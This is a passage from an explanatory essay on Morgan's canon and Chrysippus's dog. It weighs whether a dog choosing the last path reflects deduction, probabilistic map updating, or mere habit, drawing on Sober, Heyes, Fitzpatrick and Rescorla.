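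That gap matters because the dog may just have had a habit of running down the last path after two failed sniffs, and a habit would be a lower process than either deduction or updating. According to Buckner's *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, comparative psychology has long relied on the distinction between association and cognition, and maps would normally count as cognition. Anyone who uses the canon against deduction should therefore use it against maps too, at least until a dog chooses correctly at its first crossroads. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 2025 survey of over 200 comparative psychologists, who did not appear to think of the canon as separating association from cognition.

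Premise 3 is reasonable for now. Dogs pass the two-cup task, but they could do so by one of the simpler procedures.

### Is updating over maps lower than deduction?

Premise 2 requires a way of ranking the two processes, and the obvious measures disagree.

| Measure | Deduction | Updating over maps | Which is lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of processes | A rule of inference, and a way of getting from "no scent" to "not A" | An updating rule, and a way of choosing when unsure | Neither |
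| Expressive power | "Not" and "or" can apply to any subject | Maps show layouts, with degrees of confidence | Maps |
| Computational cost | One application of the rule after each sniff | At least one multiplication after each sniff, then a comparison of the maps | Deduction, slightly |
| Evolutionary age | Recent if it depends on human language, perhaps old if it doesn't | Maps are probably old, but weighing them may not be | Probably maps |
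| What the species is known to have | No independent evidence in dogs | Evidence of maps in other mammals, and of weighing chances in apes | Maps, by a little |

Counting adjustable numbers instead of processes would favour the deductive account. The map model has up to three: the starting probabilities of two paths, which fix that of the third, and the chance of missing a scent. The deductive account has at most one, the confidence the dog needs to conclude "not A" after a failed sniff. A model with more adjustable numbers can fit chance patterns in the data and then predict new cases badly. Heyes reports that the philosopher Elliott Sober used this idea to show that a "higher" explanation may have fewer adjustable numbers than a "lower" one. Sober was comparing explanations that appeal to beliefs with ones that appeal to beliefs about beliefs, but the same may be true of explanations of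 the dog's behaviour.

Three logically independent sentences can be combined using "not" and "or" to form 256 thoughts, each true under different conditions, while the map model has only three maps. But its probabilities represent degrees of confidence, which simple deduction does not.

If the dog follows Bayes's rule to the letter, each sniff requires three multiplications, two additions and three divisions. It needs only one multiplication per sniff if it never makes the weights add up to one. Deduction seems to require less computation either way, but nobody knows how much work these operations would take in a brain. Adjusting the strength of a signal may be easier for neurons than matching symbols.

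Counting the evolutionary changes each explanation requires can rank the explanations differently from asking which process is older. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, draws on Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal to explain why. If humans and a closely related species behave alike, a single mechanism inherited from a common ancestor requires fewer changes than two mechanisms that evolved separately. So if people choose the last path by deduction, that is some reason to think chimpanzees do too, and a weaker reason to think dogs do, since dogs are more distant relatives. But people may solve such easy problems by updating maps, in which case the same reasoning would favour maps in animals.

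If Morgan's canon favours capacities that a species is already known to have, the habit explanation does best. Heyes reports associative learning in every major group of vertebrates, and in honeybees, garden snails and flatworms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that the canon may be useful when researchers know that a species has a simple capacity and should rule it out before inferring a more sophisticated one. That would give them a reason to test for habits first, but little reason to prefer maps to deduction.

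Psychologists have no systematic way of choosing between conflicting claims about simplicity, according to *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology*. Morgan didn't think the canon depended on simplicity anyway. He wrote that simplicity is "no necessary criterion" of an explanation's truth, and that divine creation would be a simpler explanation of living things than evolution. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* traces the misreading of his rule as a principle of simplicity back to at least 1899.

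### Why prefer the lower process at all?

Morgan defended the rule in premise 4 by appealing to evolution. He thought each species would develop the faculties that helped it survive, so a dog might exceed humans in one faculty and fall short in another. Higher faculties evolve from lower ones, so some animals will not have the higher ones yet, and we need good reasons before assuming that a particular animal has them.

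Sober objected that this doesn't make lower faculties more probable. As Heyes explains, if each faculty can increase or decrease independently, a species could have either the higher or the lower faculty without the other.

Sober now rates Morgan's reasoning more highly. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, identify two assumptions behind it: an organism with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. They call the argument good, but they mainly aim to explain its place in Morgan's thinking, not to defend it.

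To see how the first assumption could help, suppose that 60 species have the lower faculty, 20 of them also have the higher one, and either faculty can produce a certain action. If all 60 species perform the action, the lower faculty must be responsible in at least 40. But if 50 species had the higher faculty, we could be sure that the lower one was responsible in only ten. The argument is therefore strong only if the higher faculty is rare. Under the second assumption, it is rarer, because a species that already performs the action gains nothing from a second way of producing it.

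This is hard to apply to the dog. An animal could in principle deduce without maps. Perhaps every mammal that deduces also happens to update maps, but that would need evidence. Even then, a dog with both abilities might use either at the crossroads. Deduction would bring no advantage there, but it might have evolved because it helped with problems that maps can't represent.

Fitzpatrick is sympathetic to another of Sober's ideas, that when simplicity seems to be a legitimate reason for choosing a theory, something else usually justifies the choice. One candidate is *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true. If deduction and updating make the dog's behaviour equally likely, observing it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two explanations, regardless of which process is psychologically higher.

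Other behaviour could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose we consider them equally probable, and think that a deducing dog would have a 60 per cent chance of passing the cup task with sounds, while a dog limited to maps of places would have a 30 per cent chance. If the dog failed, the probability of deduction would fall from 0.5 to about 0.36. Bräuer and colleagues found no evidence that dogs could pass this task. But a deducing dog might fail because it didn't attend to the sounds, and a dog might pass without deduction by updating probabilities over causes as well as places. The comparison depends on such details, and Morgan's canon adds nothing to it.

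### Modest and strong uses

If maps could explain the dog's behaviour, a modest use of the canon concludes only that the behaviour doesn't prove that the dog deduces, while a strong use concludes that it doesn't deduce. Fitzpatrick finds both uses in Morgan, who sometimes defended the lower explanation and sometimes only refused to accept the higher one. In the case of the rabbit, Morgan wrote that anyone who adopted the canon had to accept the simpler explanation. But at the end of the same chapter in the 1894 edition, he wouldn't dogmatically deny that animals reason, though he thought they probably don't.

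The strong use draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence. Fitzpatrick calls it "armchair denialism" to reject a higher process merely because one can think of a lower one that fits the data. If the data fit both, he argues, researchers can remain neutral. They can also err in either direction, and for much of the twentieth century many assumed without enough evidence that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees communicate by dancing. If he had accepted the lowest explanation available when he began, for example that bees simply follow the scent of returning foragers, he might never have discovered this.

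Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with *Evidentialism*, the principle that researchers should not endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over its rivals. This principle supports the modest conclusion about deduction, but it also implies that the dog's behaviour doesn't prove that it updates maps, because deduction would explain the behaviour too. A researcher who used the canon even modestly would require evidence that rules out the rivals to deduction, but wouldn't require the same for maps. Fitzpatrick objects to this imbalance as well.

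Heyes reaches a similar position while defending associative learning. She wants researchers to consider it for every new case of intelligent behaviour, but not assume it is the answer. Her example is an experiment by Horner and colleagues in which chimpanzees preferred tokens that earned food for a partner as well as themselves. The chimpanzees may have cared about the partner's needs, but the food came wrapped in paper, and Heyes suggests that they had learned to like the rustling because they heard it just before eating. Tokens that fed both animals produced twice as much rustling. To test this explanation, she proposes playing the sound from the partner's cage while the chimpanzee can see that the partner gets nothing. If rustling is the reward, the preference should remain.

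A similar test could separate habit from the other explanations of Chrysippus's dog. Suppose a dog that has hunted only where three paths meet comes to a place where four meet. It sniffs two and smells nothing. If it has a habit of running after two failed sniffs, it should run without sniffing again. A dog that deduces or updates maps still has two possible paths left, so it should sniff again if a wrong turn would take much longer than a sniff. If the dog sniffed a third path and then ran down the fourth, that would be evidence against the habit, but it wouldn't favour maps over deduction.

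Even without such results, the map model is worth proposing. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* argues that simplicity can help researchers come up with hypotheses but should play no part in choosing between them. Rescorla's model can help at the first stage because it gives researchers a definite alternative to deduction.

Rescorla claims only that his explanation is as good as the deductive one, so he needs only the modest conclusion. He doesn't need the canon for this, or any ranking of the two processes. The sentence that leads Seager to mention the canon is also modest, because it is about what *can* explain the experiments.

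Rescorla also doesn't need the canon to show how animals *might* think in a fundamentally different way from humans. Even the strong use of the canon wouldn't show that dogs actually think this way, because a dog that doesn't deduce might be running down the third path out of habit.
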